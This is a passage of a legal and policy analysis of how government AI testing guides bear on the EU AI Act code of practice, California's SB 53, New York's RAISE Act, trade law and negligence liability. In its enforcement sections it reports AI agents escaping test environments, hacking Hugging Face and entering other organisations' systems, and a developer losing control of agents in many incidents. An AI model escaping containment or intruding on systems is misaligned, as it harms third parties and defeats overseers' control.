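The code mentions the international network of AI safety institutes in its rules on identifying risks. When signatories list possible risks, they must consider information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, and other initiatives that the office endorses for this purpose, and the code gives the network as an example. If the AI Office endorsed a warning from the network about a new kind of risk, signatories would have to consider it. The provisions on testing do not mention the network, and they do not require signatories to follow the network's guide, NIST AI 800-2, or J-AISI's guide.

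The final version of the code lets signatories choose any qualified, independent evaluator, which need not be a government institute. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft had suggested testing by the AI Office and other evaluators. An institute such as UK AISI could probably serve as the evaluator if it had the capacity and both sides agreed.

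The guides are not binding, but they could still affect how the AI Office judges a test. Suppose a signatory tested a model with one prompt, recorded a low score and released the model. The network's guide advises evaluators to try different prompts and document the changes, so the office could cite it as evidence that the test fell short of the state of the art. The signatory could answer that a different method worked better for its model, but it would need evidence for that.

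Following a guide may still not be enough to show compliance with the code. The code defines "best practice" as the methods developers accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A guide that collects well-established practices could therefore describe less than the code requires. NIST AI 800-2 is a particularly uncertain measure of compliance while it remains a draft.

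Developers' own documents are also evidence of what is possible. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a draft of the code. This makes it harder for a company to call those measures unrealistic. But if regulators rely mainly on company practice, developers can keep the standard low by all doing too little. An institute's guide gives the AI Office a source that does not depend on company practice.

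### Who signed

The Commission's August 2025 list had 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers testing. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta's models can still fall under Article 55 of the Act, so its refusal mainly affects how it has to prove compliance.

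The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice. That is a better result than one would expect from the number of signatories, since many of the 26 companies do not develop frontier models.

### Fines and enforcement so far

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, but must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, although other companies and whistleblowers can send it information.

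The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking the code. If a company skipped its outside evaluation without a valid exception, the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken the Act. The missing evaluation would be useful evidence, because the company would not have followed its chosen method of demonstrating compliance. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, so a company with a good record of keeping them may pay less.

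The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it calls its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

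Enforcement then focused mainly on two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that developers needed to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

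In October the Commission said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

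By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission publicly said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules yet.

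Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. That argument looks stronger if the company already sold the model in the EU, or if the failure also raised doubts about a model it sold there. If the exemption applies broadly, the code may govern how well a company tests a model for customers but offer little protection against an accident during the tests.

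The AI Office's capacity is another limit. According to Uuk, civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked for more capacity to verify test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus says the office should have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

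### How trade law favours international standards

World Trade Organization rules give governments another reason to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting human health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows an international standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

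Peru used the rule to challenge an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as their country of origin. Peru won in 2002, and the EU changed its regulation. Only governments can bring these cases, so an AI developer that objected to a country's testing rules would need its own government to bring one.

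The institutes' guides probably do not count as international standards for this purpose. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. ISO can meet that test more easily than a network of ten institutes. If SC 42 adopted parts of the network's guide, governments would have a trade-law reason to use those parts in their regulations.

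It is also unclear how far the agreement applies to AI, because it covers products and many people use frontier models as an online service. A separate WTO agreement covers services and has a weaker rule on international standards. The Appellate Body has not been able to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a dispute can often block the result by appealing.

### Slow drafting, industry influence and paywalls

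International standards often take about three years to write, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. Delays in standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in recruitment, according to the recitals of the Omnibus. The Omnibus moved the date the rules apply from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

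The British code shows that the process can be quicker, but it started with a nearly complete text and dealt mostly with security practices that many organisations already supported. Writing a standard on testing whether a model will deceive its evaluators would require settling questions that researchers still disagree on. A code of practice is easier to revise, which is a good reason to use one for frontier models while testing methods are changing.

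Industry also has a strong position in standards committees. A large developer can afford to send several experts to meetings for years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the main European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards, but they may agree only to tests they already pass. An institute can help correct this imbalance if it has enough staff to attend and its own evidence of what better tests can find.

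Finally, many standards are expensive to read. ISO usually charges for its texts, so a researcher comparing several testing standards may have to spend hundreds of pounds. ETSI's standards are free, as are the guides from NIST, J-AISI and the network. If a law refers to a paid standard, people affected by the law may have to buy the standard to find out what the law requires.

The EU's highest court held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about defective building material, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), it decided that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on detecting nickel released from coated items. This reasoning should help people who ask the Commission for a harmonised standard on AI testing,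 but it does not make ISO's other standards free.

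## US state laws that refer to standards and guidance

A legislature can give standards legal weight without naming any of them. It can require each company to publish how it uses recognised standards, and penalise any company that does not do what it published. Each company therefore decides much of what it is legally required to do. California adopted this "describe and follow" approach in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

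### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

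A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

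- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyber-attack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

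The legislature did not define these standards and practices or give examples. ISO/IEC 42001 is plainly an international standard, but a developer could reasonably argue that NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft, is neither a national standard nor an industry consensus.

SB 53 also sets no test methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

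The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. All frontier developers face a similar ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

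A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission in a deception case, the attorney general would not have to show that the broken promise mattered to customers. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine of 3%.

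### When federal guidance can replace a state duty

SB 53 gives federal guidance direct legal force only in the reporting of critical safety incidents. Developers must normally report these to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

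The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to meet these duties. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use the alternative, any failure to meet the federal document breaches California law. Designated guidance would therefore bind that developer, even if no federal agency could enforce it, until the developer withdrew its declaration or the office ended the designation.

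The alternative does not cover the safety framework, the transparency reports, the ban on false statements or the summaries of internal risks that large developers send the office, normally every three months. A developer therefore could not follow a CAISI testing guide in place of its own framework. NIST AI 800-2 could not qualify even for incident reporting, because it is about running benchmarks. The office does not appear to have designated any document so far.

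### If a developer rejects a recommended test

Suppose CAISI publishes a final guide containing the made-up clause on testing for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and recording the method, and a large developer in California does not want to run the recommended test. The developer's obligations depend on the wording of its own framework.

If the framework does not commit the developer to CAISI's guide, the developer can decline the test. SB 53 requires it to describe its general approach to using standards, but not to justify rejecting a particular recommendation. The developer could publish a policy of considering NIST's guides and adopting the parts it finds useful. It still needs some way of assessing whether its model could carry out a catastrophic cyber-attack, because the framework has to address that risk.

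If the developer promises in its framework to follow the guide, it has to run the test or change the framework. Skipping the test without changing the framework could cost it up to $1 million. The developer may be able to avoid both the test and this cost by using the 30-day period for publishing changes. For example, it could drop the promise on 1 March, release the model without the test on 2 March, and publish the new framework with its reasons by 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the old framework still applied on 2 March because it was the only one the public could see. No court appears to have decided this question.

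If a framework instead uses a looser phrase, such as "our testing draws on CAISI guidance", the attorney general would have to prove that leaving out one recommended test was inconsistent with that phrase. A company takes less legal risk if it promises less, as with voluntary pledges. SB 53 limits this advantage by requiring every large developer to address all ten subjects, but it does not specify how much detail each one needs.

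Whatever its framework says, the developer cannot falsely claim in its transparency report that it ran CAISI's test. It does not have to list the tests it decided against, so readers may not learn that it rejected one. The report needs only summaries of the assessments and results, so the developer would have to record the method only if its framework included that duty.

CAISI could tell California's attorney general that a developer had skipped a test, but could not seek the penalty itself.

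### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. The original bill would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on published frameworks and reports.

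| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What approved federal guidance can replace | Incident reporting duties | Incident reporting duties |
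| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office will approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, as California's emergency office can.

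New York's office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This may prove the most important difference from California. If the power covers the contents of frameworks, the office could require developers to state whether they follow a named CAISI guide, and to explain why if they don't, without an amendment to the Act. A developer could challenge a rule that went beyond what the legislature had authorised.

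### Enforcement in California's first year

California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 yet. The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

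That dispute was about the meaning of a document OpenAI had written. A developer can draft its framework to give itself flexibility, and it will usually know more than the attorney general about how its staff understood the wording. A judge would still make the final decision on whether the developer had complied.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different matter, its agents' hacking of Hugging Face in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

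Neither Xinhua nor Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. SB 53 allows larger penalties but does not expressly provide for such orders. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

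Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The hack fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyber-attack counts only if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also trigger the duty to report, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the narrow coverage a mistake.

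The duty to follow a framework is wider than the duty to report incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to isolate dangerous models during tests, but its staff left one connected to the internet, the developer could owe a penalty even if nobody was hurt. The attorney general would need to find out what had happened inside the company.

### How California can check what companies say

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for having "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text largely supports this criticism. Developers have to describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit or let the state test a model.

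The state has some other ways to learn about problems, though they work best once someone already suspects a breach. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation or a specific danger to the attorney general. Bonta also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, before suing. His department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law as well, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

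*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, assesses SB 53 a year after it passed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but has them disclose evidence about those practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get the government enough information about serious incidents. It adds that California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. That decision matters for CAISI's guides, because a framework that names its test methods is much easier to check than one that promises "rigorous evaluation".

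California's legislature has also passed SB 813, which would require the state, by January 2028, to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Certification would help the state judge who is competent to test, but it is expensive for testers to stay independent of the companies they test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation.

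### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A binding agreement on classified testing might therefore excuse a developer from publishing some results, but a non-binding memorandum probably would not.

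Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to identify burdensome laws and consider withholding some broadband funding from states that had them.

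The order did not repeal any state law, and an executive order cannot do so on its own. An agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency enough authority. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has opposed every federal move towards pre-emption since the order, is therefore too broad in arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the telecommunications regulator could not override state accounting rules because Congress had not given it that power. For the same reason, a CAISI guide could not displace SB 53.

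The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a state law, for example by arguing that the law burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats Colorado's AI law as the main test case. That law originally addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might not settle whether California can make developers follow safety frameworks.

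The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably suspend the central duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act and replace them with its own federal frameworks and audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

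OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models. This plan would keep "describe and follow" and let a federal enforcer apply it nationwide. But if Congress copied SB 53 without adding a way to verify compliance, the federal law would have the same main weakness, and states could no longer correct it.

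Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Democratic Congress could agree on a federal standard. Trump could veto a standard he disliked, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SB 53 remains in force for now, and developers have until 1 January to prepare for New York's law.

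## Testing guidance as evidence in negligence cases

In the United States and England, people injured by an AI developer's carelessness can sue for negligence without relying on a law like California's SB 53. They must show that the developer had a duty to protect them. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people seek compensation even from a company they have no contract with. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's "current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development". A judge or jury decides, after the harm, how careful the developer should have been, and a government testing guide can be part of the evidence.

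### What an injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements, according to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The injured person, called the plaintiff, normally has to prove that:

1. the developer had a duty to act as a reasonably careful person would
2. it breached that duty
3. the breach caused the harm
4. the plaintiff suffered an injury or other loss that the law recognises

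Suppose a developer releases a model without testing it for dangerous cyber capabilities. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients are hurt. If CAISI had published a guide recommending the test, the patients could argue that a reasonable developer would have run it. They could also cite the guide's warnings about cyber-attacks to show that the developer should have foreseen this sort of harm.

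Courts often ask whether reasonable people should have anticipated the category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it, according to Och (2026) in *Negligence & AI*. So the patients wouldn't have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular attack. Och, a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects plaintiffs to cite widely recognised AI risks such as misuse.

The developer could still deny that it owed these patients a duty. They were not its customers, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime. Purely financial losses are also hard to recover in negligence, so a business that lost only revenue in the attack might need another type of claim. If the developer had skipped the test but nobody had been harmed, there would be no negligence claim.

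### Evidence, negligence per se and safe harbours

A government document can affect a negligence case in several ways, depending on its legal status.

| Effect | What it means | Whether an institute's guide has it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A judge or jury may consider the document and decide how much weight to give it | Yes, if the judge finds it relevant |
| Negligence per se | Breaking a rule counts as a breach of duty, unless the defendant has an excuse | No, because this requires a statute, regulation or similar law |
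| Safe harbour | Following the document protects the defendant from some or all liability | Only if a legislature provides for it |

Negligence per se lets a plaintiff rely on the defendant's violation of a law instead of arguing at length about what was reasonable. For example, a pedestrian hit by a driver who ran a red light can rely on the traffic law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, the doctrine applies only if the law was designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

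A CAISI guide might indirectly support a claim of negligence per se. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to follow the guide and then broke the promise, an injured person could base the claim on that violation of SB 53. The developer would probably reply that the legislature let only the attorney general enforce the law. No court appears to have decided the question.

### Custom and voluntary guidance in American courts

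The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, a gale off the Atlantic coast sank two coal barges being towed by two tugs. Working radio receivers would have warned the tugs' captains, but most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". For the same reason, an AI developer cannot win just by proving that none of its rivals ran a particular test.

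Under the Restatement, following a custom is evidence that a company was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence that it was not, but neither is conclusive.

When few companies do what a government guide recommends, the guide is not evidence of custom, but American courts can still admit it. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a nine-year-old girl broke her leg on playground equipment at a South Carolina school. Her family wanted the jury to see playground guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. The school had no legal duty to follow them, and the trial judge excluded them. The state's court of appeals ordered a new trial in 2000, and the state supreme court agreed in 2002.

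The playground guidelines closely parallel a CAISI guide, because a federal agency had published them as recommendations that nobody was required to follow. They were much better established, though, since the commission had first published them in 1981, while NIST AI 800-2 is a draft from January 2026.

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, published by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also cites *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), in which a federal court described advisory guidelines as "not conclusive" but "admissible as bearing on the standard of care". In an AI case, an expert witness would usually explain what a guide recommends and whether careful developers follow it. The other side could call an expert who disagreed.

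A developer can cite a guide in its defence, but proof that it followed the guide may not be enough. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), Tennessee's supreme court upheld punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, over minivan seats that collapsed in crashes. The seats met the federal strength standard, but the company had known about the danger and had not warned its customers. An AI developer that ran every recommended test, found a serious danger and released the model anyway would face a similar problem, because its test results would be evidence against it.

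### The English approach

English courts are more willing to let a profession set its own standard. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use these drugs. The patient lost after the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper.

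The House of Lords limited this test in *Bolitho* (1997), another medical case. A judge can reject the experts' opinion if it has no logical basis, although the Lords expected this to be rare.

If an English court applied *Bolam* to AI, the developer in the hospital case could win by showing that a responsible body of developers would also have released the model untested. The patients would then have to argue that this practice was illogical. A UK AISI guide could help them if it explained why the test mattered and how a company could run it at modest cost.

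It is unclear whether *Bolam* would apply. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) suggests that some jurisdictions use the *Bolam* test when an AI system has no generally accepted safety standard. But the test depends on a body of professional practice that the court can examine, and frontier model developers are few and often keep their methods secret. A court might instead treat the developer like an ordinary manufacturer and ask what a reasonable company would have done.

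Parliament can also specify in statute how courts may use guidance. The Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Britain, contains some rules that restate the law and others that are only advice. Under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, failing to follow the code does not by itself make someone guilty of an offence, but either side in a civil or criminal case can rely on the failure as tending to establish or disprove liability. Parliament has passed no such provision for UK AISI's guidance. A judge can still consider that guidance, but the parties could dispute its relevance.

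### The cost of skipping a test

Judge Hand returned to the question of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that this depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). A precaution is due if:

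B < P × L

If a test reduces the probability of an accident without eliminating it, P should be the size of that reduction. The table, whose numbers are all made up, applies the formula to the hospital attack before and after the publication of a government guide.

| | Before the guide | After the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of such an attack if the developer skips the test | 1% | 2% |
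| Share of these attacks that testing would prevent | 40% | 40% |
| P: reduction in the chance of an attack | 0.4 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| L: loss from an attack | $500 million | $500 million |
| P × L | $2 million | $4 million |
| B: cost of the test, any repairs and the delay | $5 million | $3 million |
| Is the test due? | No | Yes |

The evidence in the guide would lead a reasonable developer to estimate a higher risk of attack, even though the guide has not made an attack more likely. The guide also reduces the cost of testing by supplying a method that the developer would otherwise have had to design. In this example, neither change alone would make the test cost less than the expected loss. With only the higher estimate, the developer would spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $4 million. With only the lower cost, it would spend $3 million to avoid an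 expected loss of $2 million.

A guide could also help the developer. If the institute reported that the test predicted real attacks poorly, the estimate of P would fall. If it advised several weeks of repeated trials, as the international network's guide might for a difficult evaluation, B would rise.

Courts rarely have figures this precise, and most juries never see the formula. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way. The calculation is especially uncertain for catastrophes. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 million, which would justify a $3 million test that removed the risk. But nobody can estimate such a small probability with much confidence, and a developer could not pay for a loss of that size.

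### State defences for companies that follow NIST

Ohio has gone further than treating NIST documents as evidence. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company can defend itself against a claim that its poor security led to a data breach. It must prove that it had a written security programme, complied with it, and "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 and SP 800-53. The programme should also suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

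This is an affirmative defence, so the company has to prove it but can then win even if the plaintiff's other allegations are true. Proving it may be difficult. The law firm Vorys points out in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that many of the frameworks have no standard certification process.

The Ohio law follows NIST's revisions but gives companies a year to adopt each one. NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, so a company relying on that document for its defence had until May 2025 to conform to the revision. NIST can therefore change the conditions of a state-law defence by revising its guidance, as with other undated references.

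Texas and Colorado adapted the idea for AI, though neither created a defence to negligence claims.

| Law | Claims it covers | How a company qualifies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data security law | Tort claims over data breaches | Keep and follow a security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | In force since 2018 |
| Texas's AI law | Attorney general's actions under that law | Discover the violation in one of several ways, including red-teaming, or an internal review combined with following NIST | In force since 1 January 2026 |
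| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Attorney general's actions under that law | Find and cure the violation, and otherwise follow NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 or an accepted alternative | Due for replacement on 1 January 2027 by a law with no such defence |

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system that aims to encourage suicide. A company can owe up to $200,000 for a violation that it cannot cure. It has a defence if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming, whether or not it follows NIST's guidance. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, it must also "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

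Under the Texas law, following NIST's framework gives a company a defence only if the company also discovers its violation. Fryc describes the defence more broadly, as available to companies that comply with the framework. The law also bars private lawsuits under its own provisions. A negligence suit by an injured person would be a different claim, and this defence would not apply to it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) limited its defence even more clearly, allowing it only in actions brought by the attorney general and leaving all other claims and defences unaffected. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

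Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no NIST defence. It preserves product liability law, and complying with the act does not excuse a breach of any other law. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the loss of the defence less significant than it appears (*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). The legislature also removed the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, one of the main duties the defence had covered.

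Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would give AI developers a safe harbour from product liability suits. To qualify, developers would have to test their systems in line with industry best practices and send the state attorney general a data sheet that included their red-teaming results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes that developers certified by an approved private body be protected from liability for their customers' misuse.

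A safe harbour gives companies a reason to test and makes their legal risk more predictable. But its value depends on the document it is based on. NIST AI 800-2, for example, does not list the dangers that every developer must test for. If a legislature protected everyone who followed it, a developer could run a careful, well-documented test of the wrong capability and escape liability. If the guide were only evidence, a jury could take that failure into account.

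### How persuasive a guide would be

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes one of the fullest arguments for using NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework against developers. NIST lets companies apply the framework according to their resources and capabilities. The paper argues that frontier developers have the money and expertise to apply most or all of it, and that they have publicly acknowledged the risks. It also notes that the 2023 White House commitments named the framework as a source of shared standards.

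The paper then points to the Generative AI Profile's recommendation to have a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It relies on a 2024 assessment to find that many frontier developers did not appear to follow this advice, and argues that this failure could be a breach of their duty of care. A developer could reply that if most of the industry ignored the recommendation, it was not yet the standard. *The T.J. Hooper* weakens that reply but does not defeat it, because the plaintiff would still have to convince a jury that the whole industry was careless.

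*Operational Agency* (2026) also draws on NIST's framework to describe what a "reasonable AI developer" would do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers could cite a future NIST standard in their defense to show they had not been reckless.

Och is more cautious. She expects courts to build the standard from industry practice, companies' own policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, and to reach different answers in different places. Plaintiffs may also argue that a company's public commitment to best practices created a duty that it failed to meet. A developer that had promised to follow a CAISI guide would then find it much harder to dismiss the guide as optional.

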